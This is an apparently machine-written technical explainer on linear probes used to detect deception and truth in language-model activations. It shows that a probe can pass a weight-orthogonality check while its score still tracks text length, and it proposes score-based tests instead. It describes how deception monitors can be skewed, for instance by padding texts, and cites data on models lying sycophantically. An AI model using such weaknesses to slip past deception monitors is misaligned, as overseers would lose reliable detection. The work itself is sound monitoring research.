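# Linear probes that follow a nuisance variable although their weights are orthogonal to it

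## Linear probes, nuisance variables and shortcuts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept in a neural network's internal activations. Researchers train probes on language models to separate true statements from false ones, or honest answers from deceptive ones, and some propose using them to monitor deployed models automatically. The probe gives each text a score, and people usually take high accuracy on labelled test texts as evidence that the score measures the concept. But the score may also follow an attribute that correlated with the concept in the training data, such as text length or prompt wording. A common safeguard is to train a second probe for the suspect attribute and check that the two probes' weights are orthogonal. A probe can pass this test even when its score closely follows the attribute.

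### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector. The models used in Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, include Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each vector. To get a single vector x for a whole text, the researcher picks a layer and either takes the last token's vector, as Kumar did, or averages the vectors of all the tokens. Training the probe does not change the model.

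The probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each activation in x, and a constant b. Its score, also called the logit, is w·x + b, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, plus b. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a yes or no.

There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability through the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and chooses w and b to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means method needs no such fitting and sets w to the average activation vector of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies both methods to deception. Its difference-of-means probe uses the mean of the deceptive activations minus the mean of the honest ones as w and puts a threshold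 on the resulting score.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give quite different vectors from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, where the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated feature then affects any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel this effect, whereas the difference of means stays on it. Marks and Tegmark also correct the difference of means by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and the matrix lists it for every pair of coordinates in x. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it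 always lies between −1 and 1.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. Kumar's deception probes reached at least 0.998 on clean test data at all four model sizes.

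### How a nuisance variable gets into the score

Suppose we train a probe to detect deception. Its target T is 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, and N is 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one. In this example, length is a nuisance variable, which *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) defines as an attribute distinct from the target that may be correlated with it. Half the training texts are deceptive, and three quarters of the deceptive texts are long, compared with one quarter of the honest ones.

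Suppose further that deception shifts the activations by a vector u and text length shifts them by a vector v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, so that x = Tu + Nv plus noise. The mean activation is then u + 0.75v for the deceptive texts and 0.25v for the honest ones. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the weight vector w = u + 0.5v, and the score of any text, noise aside, is T + 0.5N. The term 0.5N comes entirely from the imbalance in the training texts and would vanish if both classes had equal shares of long texts.

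| Text | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deceptive, short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every deceptive text scores at least 1 in the last column and every honest text at most 0.5, so the AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes. A score equal to T alone does just as well. Klein makes the general argument that T + αN has an AUROC of 1 for any α between 0 and 1, yet changes when N changes and T does not. A probe shortcut is this dependence of the score on the nuisance variable when the target is held fixed. In the example, padding a short honest text moves its score halfway towards deception. Someone who used the average score to compare deception in long and short conversations would find more in the long ones, even if the model never deceived.

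When activations are noisy, accuracy is an even worse guide to whether a probe follows length. Length then helps predict the label wherever the length imbalance holds, so adding some of it to the score can raise the AUROC on test texts from the same collection. The problem appears only on texts where the correlation between length and deception doesn't hold.

Imbalances of this kind are common in deception data. In Kumar's main dataset, the honest and deceptive examples differ only in the system prompt, the instruction placed before the conversation, so a probe can learn any difference in style that the prompts cause. In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite the instruction. Kumar separated these examples from the real lies in the test set and found almost the same AUROC for both (0.999 and 0.998 for the 4B model).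 The probe apparently detects that the model was given a deceptive prompt, whatever the answer. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that several earlier lie-detection probes were trained on data in which the system prompt alone predicts the label.

Length is a recurring nuisance variable. In an experiment on 20 geographical facts, *Rift* (2026) used longer prompts for lying than for honest answers. The score was a rank measure computed from a small model's activations rather than the output of a linear probe, but the same comparison applies to probes. It was 0.238 for the lies and 0.160 for the honest prompts. Padding the honest prompts with filler to equal length raised their score to 0.179, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap. The AUROC was 1.000 before and after padding. *Rift* concludes that the gap reflects deception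 and not length, which is true of most of it.

Deceptive answers can also be shorter than truthful ones, as they tended to be in the dialogue game of *RogueAI* (2026). A probe that had learned to treat length as evidence of deception would give these answers lower deception scores. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a dataset of methodology claims in which the specious claims are systematically shorter than the plausible ones, and length alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.81. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds strong correlations between response length and established scores for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

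If length predicts the label in a dataset, that is a reason to test whether a score follows length, but it does not prove that the score does. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tested a score meant to identify unfair responses, built from a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). In the original data, response length predicted the fairness label with an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.996, so those data could not show which of the two the score followed. The researchers predicted that it would follow length, and instructed the model to respond in ways that broke the link between length and label. Contrary to their prediction, the score correlated strongly with the label in all four conditions, always with the same sign, while its correlation with length was strongly negative in one condition and positive in another.

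### The cosine check

Many researchers use cosine similarity to test whether a probe follows a nuisance variable. To check a deception probe for text length, for example, they label the texts as long or short, train a second probe on those labels, and compare the two probes' weight vectors, w and n. The cosine similarity is cos(w, n) = w·n / (|w||n|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it is close to zero, they conclude that the deception probe does not follow length.

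In the example above, the check correctly flags w = u + 0.5v. A difference-of-means probe for length on the same texts gives n = v + 0.5u, and its cosine with w is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one probe for the task label and one for the shortcut attribute at every layer, and measures entanglement as the absolute cosine between their weights. Singh interprets a low value to mean that the shortcut may be recoverable but stays geometrically separate from the task and is less likely to drive predictions. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) includes the same comparison for a model of chemical structures, with sequence length among the nuisance directions.

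Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained logistic-regression probes for six states of a model, including whether a prompt presents the task as a scored test and whether it presents the stakes as high. Across five models, the largest absolute cosine between any two probes' weight vectors was 0.25, and the average stayed below 0.06. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the six states are structurally independent and do not reflect a single confound. Their own data leave room for doubt, because one common direction accounted for 68 to 97 percent of the variance in the raw differences of means. They describe this direction as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt. The activations therefore moved in much the same way in all six contrasts, even though the weight vectors were nearly orthogonal.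 To find out whether the six probes' scores also rise and fall together, one would have to compare the scores themselves.

A small cosine is also unsurprising, because almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) puts the chance level at about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Even two vectors for the same concept can point in quite different directions. In that study, a trained probe for refusals and the difference of means for refusals had a cosine of only 0.46 at the same layer. For 150 probes on two models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares both kinds of vector with the activation pattern, a vector that describes how the activations vary with the probe's score. The difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99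 with this pattern, while the trained weights had a median of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The paper's explanation is that a probe can put weight on some coordinates only to cancel noise they share with informative ones.

A variable's read-out vector can differ from its encoding direction. The read-out vector is the weight vector of a probe trained to read the variable off the activations. The encoding direction, estimated by a difference of means, is the direction in which the activations move when the variable changes. If the read-out vector for deception, w, is orthogonal to the read-out vector for length, n, then moving x along n doesn't change the deception score. But when a text gets longer, its activations move along the encoding direction for length, which may differ from n and need not be orthogonal to w, so the deception score can still change.

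Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) argue in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that ordinary cosine similarity is weak because it treats all dimensions equally, although only those in which the data vary can affect a probe's performance. Two probes with orthogonal weights can therefore give correlated scores if the activations they weight vary together. We still need to find out when probes with a near-zero cosine rely on a shortcut, and which tests on the scores should replace the cosine check. One such test could compare long and short texts that share the same deception label.

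### What activations contain, what a score follows, what a model uses

Researchers often run together three questions about probes, and evidence on one of them can look like evidence on another.

Activations contain a variable if some probe could recover it from them, and they often contain length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) finds that the length signal in text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) is so persistent that after centering it moves into the new leading directions. But a variable can be present in x without affecting a particular score, since w may not pick it up.

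A probe may read a direction that the model does not use to produce its output. Li and colleagues could read the intended audience of an answer, expert or child, from the activations of a 30-billion-parameter model with 99 percent accuracy. When they added the probe's weight vector to the activations during generation, the behaviour they measured hardly changed, a state they call "read-only". They tested only the probe's own direction, so the model may still use the information along another one. Such mismatches may arise because, according to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), least-squares probes trained without a penalty on large weights concentrate on low-variance directions, and swapping activations along those directions does not change the model's output faithfully.

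The deception example raises a separate question about what a probe's score follows. Klein studies this by editing the input text of a frozen model and watching the score, and notes that the measurements concern what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it. A deception score can rise with length even if the model never considers length in deciding whether to deceive. Conversely, a model may rely on length while a well-trained probe for some other concept ignores it. Singh's experiments bear mostly on the model, because they track the fine-tuned model's accuracy rather than a probe's. A low cosine that accompanies a robust model in those experiments is therefore not direct evidence that the probe's score is free of the shortcut.

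## A two-dimensional example in which orthogonal weights give correlated scores

A probe's score can follow text length even when the training texts are perfectly balanced and the cosine is exactly zero. In the earlier example, by contrast, the cosine check correctly flagged the deception probe that followed length, and balanced training texts would have prevented the problem. The following example uses two coordinates to show how a score can follow length despite both safeguards.

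### An entangled probe passes and a clean one fails

Let the target T be +1 for a deceptive text and −1 for an honest one, and let the nuisance variable N be +1 for a long text and −1 for a short one. T and N are independent, so half of the texts in each class are long. Each activation vector has two coordinates:

x = T(1, 0) + N(1, 1) + a very small amount of noise

Deception moves only the first coordinate, while length moves both. Leaving the noise aside, x₁ = T + N and x₂ = N.

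The mean activation is (1, 0) for deceptive texts and (−1, 0) for honest ones, because long and short texts cancel out within each class. The difference of means therefore points along w = (1, 0), and this probe's score is x₁ = T + N. The best probe for length is n = (0, 1), because x₂ = N. The cosine between w and n is 0, so the deception probe passes the check.

| Text | x | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (1, −1) |
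|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, long | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, short | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Honest, long | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Honest, short | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The covariance of T + N with N is the average of TN + N², which is 0 + 1 = 1. The variance of T + N is 2 and the variance of N is 1, so the deception score's correlation with length is 1/√2, or 0.71. Its correlation with deception is also 0.71, because T and N enter the score in the same way. The AUROC is 0.875 for either variable. For deception, the deceptive text outscores the honest one in three of the four possible pairings, and in the fourth both score 0 and the noise determines which ranks higher. The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether this is a deception probe or a length probe.

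The probe in the last column of the table doesn't have this fault. Its weights are (1, −1), and its score is x₁ − x₂ = T, which separates the classes perfectly. The score doesn't change with length because the negative weight on x₂ subtracts the length that x₁ contains. But the probe's cosine with n is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so it fails the check.

Logistic regression would have found the clean probe here without any length labels. The points are arranged as in the hypothetical truth model by Marks and Tegmark, who note that on perfectly separable data logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator, the direction with the widest gap between the classes. The gap is 1.41 along (1, −1) rescaled to unit norm. There is no gap along (1, 0), because short deceptive texts and long honest texts both land at 0. Marks and Tegmark's covariance correction, applied to (1, 0), also gives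 a vector along (1, −1).

Logistic regression can still follow the nuisance variable. A heavy penalty on large weights pulls its solution towards the difference of means, and noise has a similar effect, as the next calculation shows.

### The covariance of two scores

The cosine went wrong because it depends only on the weights, while a correlation also depends on how the activations vary. Write μ for the mean activation. The score w·x differs from its mean by w·(x − μ), and n·x differs from its mean by n·(x − μ). The covariance of the scores is the average product of these two differences, and since w and n are constants, they can come out of the average:

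cov(w·x, n·x) = wᵀΣn

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and wᵀΣn is the sum of all its entries after multiplying the entry in row i and column j by wᵢ and nⱼ. Dividing by the standard deviations of the scores gives the correlation:

corr(w·x, n·x) = wᵀΣn / √(wᵀΣw × nᵀΣn)

In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. For w = (1, 0) and n = (0, 1), wᵀΣn equals that covariance, so the correlation between the scores is 1/√2, as before. For the clean probe, wᵀΣn is 1 − 1 = 0.

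The formula for the cosine is the same expression without Σ. The cosine and the correlation are equal for every pair of probes if and only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all coordinates have the same variance and no two covary. If orthogonal probes always had uncorrelated scores, Σn would be orthogonal to every vector orthogonal to n, and so would be a multiple of n. This holds for every n only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. Ying and colleagues' Mahalanobis cosine similarity includes Σ and therefore equals the correlation of the two scores.

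The failure doesn't depend on comparing a difference-of-means probe for deception with a better probe for length. It also occurs if we add independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate and fit both probes by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error. The covariance matrix then has variances of 3 and 2, and the covariance is still 1. Least squares multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the covariance of x with the label, which gives weights along (2, −1) for deception and (1, 2) for length.

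These vectors are orthogonal, yet the correlation between their scores is 5/√150, or 0.41. The deception score is 2T + N plus noise, and its correlation with length is 0.32. Least squares leaves some length in the score because removing all of it would require a larger negative weight on x₂, which would add more error from the noise in x₂ than it would remove from length. The cosine therefore doesn't reveal the dependence between the scores, even though the texts are balanced and both probes are the best linear probes by the least-squares criterion.

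### Changing the coordinates changes the cosine

We can also write the activations of the original example in the coordinates z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂, so that z = (T, N). The entangled score T + N then has weights (1, 1), the length score N has weights (0, 1), and the clean score T has weights (1, 0). Every text keeps the scores it had in the table, but the entangled probe now has a cosine of 0.71 with the length probe, and the clean probe has a cosine of 0 with it. The check gives the right answer in these coordinates because the covariance matrix of z is the identity.

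The same can be done with any invertible matrix D. If we replace x with Dx and multiply each weight vector by the inverse transpose of D, all scores stay the same, but the angles between weight vectors generally change. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applies this argument to whole networks by transforming a hidden layer by D and undoing the change in the next layer's weights. In a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, this changed the outputs by at most 0.000015 and left every prediction the same, but it changed the cosine between pairs of hidden activation vectors by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average change was 0.05. These cosines are between activations, not probe weights, but both kinds depend on the coordinates.

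Cain describes one choice of D, called whitening, that turns the covariance matrix into the identity. In whitened coordinates, the cosine between two probes' weights is the correlation between the probes' scores.

Researchers routinely change coordinates when they standardize activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. To express the probe's weights in the original coordinates, they must divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* makes this conversion, and so does *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) before it computes any cosines. The conversion affects the result. In the example, the clean probe's cosine with the length probe is −0.71 in the original coordinates and −0.58 in standardized ones.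 Standardizing doesn't make the cosine a reliable check either, because it equalizes the variances but leaves the covariance between coordinates in place. The entangled probe's cosine with the length probe is still 0.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a related problem in embeddings learned by linear models. For some of these models the training doesn't fix the cosines, and for others the penalty on the weights controls them implicitly. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that don't constrain angles, not from the cosine itself. This is a fair defence of the measure, but the orthogonality check still has the problem, because when someone trains a deception probe and a length probe separately, neither objective includes the angle between their weights.

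*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves a similar result for softmax classifiers, which include language models. Such a classifier has a vector for each label (for a language model, each token). It takes the dot product of each label vector with the activations and converts the results into probabilities. Adding the same vector c to every label vector changes all the dot products by the same amount, which cancels in the conversion. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, but the cosines between label vectors can change. For two different label vectors a and b, c = −(a + b)/2 turns them into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, whose cosine is −1. Another choice of c makes the cosine 1.

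Subtracting the mean label vector from every label vector removes this freedom. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that we still can't infer the probabilities from the cosine, because two labels with a low cosine can both have high probability for the same inputs.

A pair of yes/no probes is closer to a sigmoid classifier, in which each label has its own probability and several can apply at once. For these classifiers, Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. With two probes, the cosine gives very little information, because each of the four combinations of yes and no occurs somewhere in the activation space unless the weight vectors lie along the same line. The cosine doesn't show how often real texts produce each combination.

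### Which vector should stand for the nuisance

In the example, length has the read-out vector (0, 1) and the encoding direction (1, 1). The probe's weights are orthogonal to one of these but not the other, so the result of the check depends on which one is used to represent length.

| Deception probe | Correlation of its score with N | Cosine with the read-out vector (0, 1) | Cosine with the encoding direction (1, 1) |
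|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), entangled | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1), clean | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

Orthogonality to the read-out vector does not limit how strongly a probe's scores correlate with length. Suppose length moves the activations along (k, 1) instead of (1, 1). The best length probe is still (0, 1) and the difference of means for deception is still (1, 0), so their cosine is 0 for every k. The deception score becomes T + kN, and its correlation with length is k/√(1 + k²), which is 0.95 for k = 3 and 0.995 for k = 10.

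The encoding direction does offer a guarantee, though a narrow one. Let d be the mean activation of all long texts minus the mean activation of all short texts, pooled over deceptive and honest ones. If a share p of the texts is long, the covariance of x with N works out as 2p(1 − p)d. Taking the dot product with w gives

cov(w·x, N) = 2p(1 − p) × w·d

So if w is exactly orthogonal to d, the score has zero linear correlation with N on those texts. Long and short texts then have the same average score, whatever the covariance matrix is.

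This holds only for the texts from which the researcher computed d, because d depends on the mix of texts. In the earlier imbalanced example, three quarters of the deceptive texts and a quarter of the honest ones are long. Long texts are therefore more often deceptive than short ones, so d includes part of the deception shift and equals (3, 2). The weight vector (2, −3) is orthogonal to d and gives the score 2T − N. On these texts the score is uncorrelated with length, because the higher share of deceptive texts among the long ones raises their average score by exactly as much as the −N term lowers it. On balanced texts only the −N term remains correlated with length, and the score's correlation with length is −0.45.

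The same score shows that a probe can have zero correlation with length over the whole dataset and still depend on length when the target is fixed. Among deceptive texts, 2T − N is 1 for a long text and 3 for a short one. Among honest texts, it is −3 for a long text and −1 for a short one. A long text therefore always scores 2 points lower than a short one with the same target. The clean score T has a correlation of 0.5 with length on the imbalanced texts, because length and deception are correlated there. Requiring orthogonality to the pooled d would therefore mean rejecting the clean probe in favor of 2T − N, which uses the length shortcut.

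Rescaling can also break the guarantee. If a researcher rescales the activations and converts w accordingly, the dot product w·d stays the same. It changes if w and d are in different coordinates, such as standardized for w and raw for d, or if the researcher retrains the probe by difference of means after rescaling. For example, let the activations be T(1, 1) + N(1, −1), where T is deception, N is length, and the two are independent with equal variance. The difference-of-means score is then 2T, which does not depend on length. Doubling the first coordinate changes the directions to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not orthogonal. Retraining then gives a score of 5T + 3N, which has a correlation of 0.51 with length.

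### How much a small cosine can matter

In practice no cosine is exactly zero, and researchers treat values such as 0.05 as if they were zero. Whether this is harmless depends on how far the nuisance variable moves the activations and how much the score varies for other reasons, neither of which the cosine measures.

Take a weight vector w of length 1. Suppose the mean activation shifts by a vector of length 10 from short to long texts, and the cosine between w and this shift is 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees. The average score then rises by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the scores within each length group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, this rise is 2.5 standard deviations. A random long text then outscores a random short one with probability Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.96, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With equally many long and short texts, the correlation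 between score and length is 0.78. These numbers are illustrative, but a trained probe can easily have such a small spread if it puts more weight on low-variance directions, as the least-squares probes in *Pretty Linear Liars* do.

Whether a cosine of 0.05 stands out from chance depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, the standard deviation is 0.014, so a cosine of 0.05 is almost four standard deviations from the mean, and a careful researcher might notice it. In 400 dimensions, the standard deviation is itself 0.05.

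However, a cosine within the chance spread can still be harmful. If the cosine in the calculation above were 0.014, the chance spread for 5,376 dimensions, instead of 0.05, the AUROC for length would still be about 0.69. Bringing it down to 0.55 would require a cosine below 0.004, about a quarter of the chance spread. Comparing a cosine with chance helps decide whether two vectors are related, but it doesn't show how far a score moves when texts get longer. Dividing the shift in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores measures this movement directly and requires only the scores.

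### Weights and encoding directions in real data

The distinction between read-out vectors and encoding directions became prominent in brain imaging, where researchers had often taken a classifier's large weights to show where a mental process occurs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weight vector a filter and the encoding direction an activation pattern. One of their examples has the same structure as the one above: one sensor records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best classifier has weights 1 and −1, although the second sensor contains no brain signal. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* contains a similar warning, with head motion as the disturbance.

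In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the means of two classes differ by 3 in the first channel and are equal in the second. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated and adding the channels cancels much of it. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The weight vector lies along (1, 2) and the pattern along (1, 0), so the cosine between these two vectors for the same variable is only 0.45.

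Haufe and colleagues also show how to compute a pattern from a weight vector. For a single score, the pattern is the covariance matrix times the weight vector, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, this turns the length probe (0, 1) into the encoding direction (1, 1), and the clean deception probe (1, −1) into (1, 0). The entangled probe (1, 0) becomes a vector along (2, 1), the sum of the encoding directions for deception and length, so the mixture is visible in its pattern but not in its weights. Apart from a scale factor, wᵀΣn is the dot product of the deception probe's weights with the length probe's pattern. Haufe and colleagues conclude that weights can be interpreted directly only if the channels are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of brain data. For the weights and pattern to point the same way in general, the channels must also have equal variances.

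The gap between a probe's weights and its pattern is even wider in large language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained 150 probes on 25 reasoning tasks, at three layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers took activations from a model's step-by-step solution and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer at once. Each probe predicted whether the inserted activation would lead to the correct answer. The median cosines between weights and pattern given earlier correspond to angles of about 73 degrees for LLaMA and 77 degrees for Qwen, so a typical probe's weights were closer to orthogonal to its pattern than to parallel. This shows that researchers can't substitute one vector for the other in these models, but it doesn't show how often the cosine check fails, because the experiment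 didn't include a nuisance probe.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between the weights of these two versions was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means.

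*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* found lower agreement when it split the topics in its data into halves and estimated a direction from each. For English texts in the model it calls E2B, the agreement at the last token was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for logistic-regression weights. With activations averaged over all tokens, it was 0.72 and 0.18. For Yoruba texts at the last token, it was 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method found a reproducible direction. The comparison used a fixed penalty and wasn't repeated at layers chosen to make the probe weights stable, so a better-tuned probe might do better. Still, if two probes for the same concept can have a cosine of 0.18, a small cosine between a deception probe and a length probe is poor evidence that they measure different things.

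The difference of means has other advantages besides its stability. Marks and Tegmark found that it classifies about as accurately as logistic regression and finds directions with more causal influence on the model's output. *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also recommends it for specifying a concept. The paper models activations as an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, much like the worked example, and defines a family of directions that runs from the filter to the pattern. On Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the background, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern. But a direction that describes well how a concept moves the activations is not necessarily a good set of weights for measuring that concept. In the worked example, deception moves the activations along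 (1, 0), but using (1, 0) as the weights gives the score T + N.

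## Truth probes with near-zero cosine similarity that transfer to each other

The mismatch between cosines and scores in the two-dimensional example also occurs in a large language model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained truth probes on several kinds of statement and tested each probe on the other kinds. They averaged the layer 33 activations of Llama-3.3-70B over the tokens of each answer and fitted logistic regressions to these averages, with a very weak penalty on large weights.

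Five of the datasets contain true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Two more contain lies that depend on the user. For the sycophantic lying dataset, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again after introducing the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. The second answer counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. For the expectation-inverted dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie.

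All the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new texts from their own dataset. The definitional probe also reached 0.99 on empirical statements, while the sycophancy probe reached only 0.60 on definitional ones. Yet the ordinary cosine between the weight vectors was near zero for most pairs of datasets, whether or not the probes transferred. The definitional and empirical probes therefore look unrelated by cosine, although one can replace the other almost perfectly.

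Ying and colleagues then computed the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts. A linear fit on this measure explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine predicted the ranking of the pairs somewhat better than it predicted their AUROC values, with a squared rank correlation of 0.75, so even these tiny cosines contained some information about which probes transfer.

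Simulations gave the same result with a larger gap. The researchers generated labelled data in 500 to 1,000 dimensions, a few of which held most of the variance, and compared probes at varying angles. Across five distributions, some with heavy tails or skew, R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

The same study also shows the problem without a regression line. The researchers trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five weight vectors were exactly orthogonal to one another, and each separated true from false with high accuracy across the domains. If two classifiers each label 90 percent of the same texts correctly, they must agree on at least 80 percent of them. Accurate probes for the same label therefore can't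 give unrelated answers, even when their weights are orthogonal.

### Weights in quiet dimensions

The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along a small number of directions. Ying and colleagues put the effective number below 100 in their main text and below 200 in an appendix. A probe's weights along the thousands of other directions, where the activations barely vary, have little effect on its scores but count fully in the cosine similarity.

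For example, suppose two weight vectors share a component of length 1 along a direction in which the activations have a standard deviation of 1. Each vector also has a component of length 10 in directions where the standard deviation is 0.01, and these two components are orthogonal. The dot product of the vectors is 1 and their squared lengths are 101, so their cosine is about 0.01. If the activations in different directions are uncorrelated, the shared component contributes 1 to the variance of each score and the other component contributes 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The correlation between the scores is therefore 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

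*Pretty Linear Liars* explains why a least-squares probe would put so much weight on quiet directions. The explanation uses principal components, which are orthogonal directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight along one of them is

weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance of the activations along that direction with the quantity the probe predicts, σ² is their variance, λ is the penalty on large weights and n is the number of training examples. Without a penalty, the probe divides by the variance alone. Even a direction unrelated to the predicted quantity has some covariance with it by chance, typically σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of that quantity. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. A penalty prevents this because the denominator can't fall below λ/n.

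Such a direction contributes little to the score, because its weight times σ is σ_f/√n, however small σ is. But thousands of these contributions can add up and make the probe overfit. In an experiment that predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B activations, the unpenalized probe's squared error was 0.05 on its training prompts and 0.38 on new ones.

In the same experiment, the researchers also searched for the direction along which swapping activations between two people best changed the model's answer about the birth year. The unpenalized probe was at 84.7 degrees to this direction (a cosine of 0.09). With a penalty chosen by the effect of such swaps, the angle fell to 26.3 degrees (a cosine of 0.90). In a small transformer they also tested, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 92 percent of the unpenalized probe's squared weight.

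This theory covers least-squares probes for numerical quantities, and the researchers leave the logistic case open, so it is only a likely explanation for the near-zero cosines between the truth probes. Those probes were trained with a weak penalty, and each dataset had far fewer training texts than the activations had coordinates. One could test this explanation directly by increasing the penalty and checking whether the cosines between probes that transfer well also increase.

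### From correlation to AUROC

In their follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison in eight settings: four layers of Llama-3.3-70B, two smaller models, and two other groups of probes, one for gender and one for standard language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. The Mahalanobis cosine had an R² above 0.93 in every setting. The ordinary cosine's R² ranged from 0.06 for the language tasks to 0.72 for gender. In the original truth setting it was 0.44, lower than the 0.56 in the first study.

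The follow-up also tested a simpler version that uses the variance of each coordinate but ignores the covariances, which is equivalent to standardizing the activations before taking an ordinary cosine. With this version, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.44 for the truth probes and from 0.94 to 0.002 for the language tasks. So standardizing doesn't fix the cosine in real activations, just as it didn't in the two-dimensional example.

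To explain the straight line, the researchers use the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Call this ratio s. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each class are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Let z be the largest value of s that any linear probe could reach on these texts. The Mahalanobis cosine between the probe and the best possible one is then

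(s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

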